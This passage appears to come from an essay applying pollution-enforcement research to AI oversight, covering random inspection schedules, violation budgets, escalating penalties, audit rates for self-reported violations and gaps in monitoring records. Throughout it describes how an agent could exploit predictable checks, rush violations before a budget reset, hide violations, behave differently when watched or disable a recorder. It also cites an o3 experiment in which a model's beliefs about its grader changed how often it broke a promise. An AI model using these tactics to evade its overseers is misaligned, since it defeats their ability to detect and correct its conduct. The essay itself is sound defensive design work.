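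An overseer can check at random without leaving long gaps. Checking every twentieth episode will always catch an agent that violates in 20 consecutive episodes, but an agent that knew the schedule could avoid every check. It is better to check one random episode in each block of 20, which catches a run of 20 violating episodes at least 75% of the time, wherever the run starts. The agent must not be able to tell when a check has happened, or it would know that the rest of the block would go unchecked.

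To test whether an agent responds to inspection, the overseer could tell it that it is being watched in a random half of episodes and compare violations in the two halves. If violations occurred in 2% of unannounced episodes and 1% of announced ones, the overseer would need about 2,300 episodes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the announcement lowered the 2% rate by only 1.6% of its value, matching the average gap in air pollution, the overseer would need about 3 million in each. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores inspection.

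The o3 experiment gives some reason to run such a test. It found that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how often it breaks a promise, though it did not test beliefs about being watched.

### Should the agent see its budget and reset date?

An overseer could make the reset date random, so that the agent can't predict it and rush to use its budget beforehand. The overseer could still show the agent its remaining budget, since the double-pendulum agent performed worse when it couldn't see this.

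In the earlier example of an expiring budget, the agent may commit one violation every five steps. A violation gains 6 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The best policy always commits the violation, and 66% of the time it does so on the last step before the reset.

Now suppose the budget resets after each step with probability 0.2, so that periods still last five steps on average. Let $\Delta$ be the value of having an unused violation at the start of a step. Saving it makes a difference only if no reset follows, which has probability 0.8. If the agent accepts gains of 6 and turns down gains of 1, then

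$$\Delta=0.1\times 6+0.9\times 0.8\,\Delta,$$

which gives $\Delta\approx 2.14$. Saving the violation is worth $0.8\times 2.14\approx 1.71$, so the agent is right to turn down a gain of 1 at every step. It has no last step to prepare for, and it commits a violation in only about 36% of periods. Two resets can still fall close together by chance, so the overseer might also want a limit on the rate. This is a calculation about an ideal agent, and experiments would have to show whether trained agents behave the same way.

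### Penalties that rise with repeated violations

An overseer can also make penalties depend on an agent's record. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA labels some plants high-priority violators and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines until they fix the problem. A Texas oil refinery, for example, paid double for a small release in 2012 because it already had that label.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using a model in which plants weigh the cost of new pollution controls against the fines and inspections they expect. According to the model, removing the escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its current level without escalation, regulators would have to raise fines by 519%.

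Blundell and colleagues find, in the working-paper version of their study, that making the penalties rise more steeply than they already do would have only a small effect. They use more than 2.3 million quarterly records of individual plants. The results are simulations, and no regulator removed the escalation to test them. They also concern total pollution, not its timing.

Whether an escalating penalty spreads violations out depends on how quickly it rises. Suppose an agent gains 3 from each violation, and the penalty is 2 for the first violation and 4 for any other within the next 100 steps. The agent does best by committing one violation and then waiting 100 steps before the next. But if the overseer raises the penalty only after a review at the end of the day, the agent can commit ten violations that day at a penalty of 2 each, for a net gain of 10. The penalty should therefore rise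 as soon as a violation occurs.

### When unused budget carries over

An agent that can save unused budget gains from an uncounted violation even when it has enough budget to cover it. Stranlund, Costello and Chavez (2005), in *Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable*, analyse this problem for firms that report their own emissions. A firm that hides a ton of emissions keeps a permit for later. They recommend a high penalty for false reports, and argue that a high penalty for having too few permits can't replace monitoring.

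Suppose the regulator audits a firm with probability $\pi$ and charges a penalty $\gamma$ for each ton it finds unreported. If the firm holds enough permits and expects a price of $p$ next period, it does best to report truthfully when

$$(1-\pi)\,\beta p<\pi\gamma,$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future. The left side is the expected value of the permit that the firm saves by hiding a ton, and the right side is the expected penalty. With a price of $79 and no discounting, the penalty must exceed $34 if the regulator audits 70% of reports and $147 if it audits 35%.

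*An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2011) tested the theory on 72 students, who earned money by producing goods and trading the permits they needed. The penalty for each unreported unit was $60 in experimental money. When the audit rate fell from 70% to 35%, the share of false reports rose from 8% to 27%. The share of decisions that left a student short of permits rose only from 4% to 8%, even though the penalty for a shortage was $20 a unit in every period but the last. Production also rose, which in a real market would mean more pollution.

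For an agent, the multiplier $\lambda$ takes the place of the permit price. If the overseer checks 5% of episodes and the agent doesn't discount the future, the penalty for each hidden violation must exceed $0.95\lambda/0.05=19\lambda$, which is 95 when $\lambda=5$. The rule matters most for agents that report their own violations, as a language model might, and it assumes that they respond to expected penalties as firms do. The students' behaviour supports it only by analogy.

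Automatic records reduce the need for self-reports, but someone can switch a recorder off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air monitors stopped working when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An overseer should log every gap in an agent's record and check whether gaps coincide with tempting opportunities to violate. If the agent can influence the recorder, the overseer could count each unexplained gap against the budget as if the agent had violated throughout, so the agent would gain nothing by causing one.
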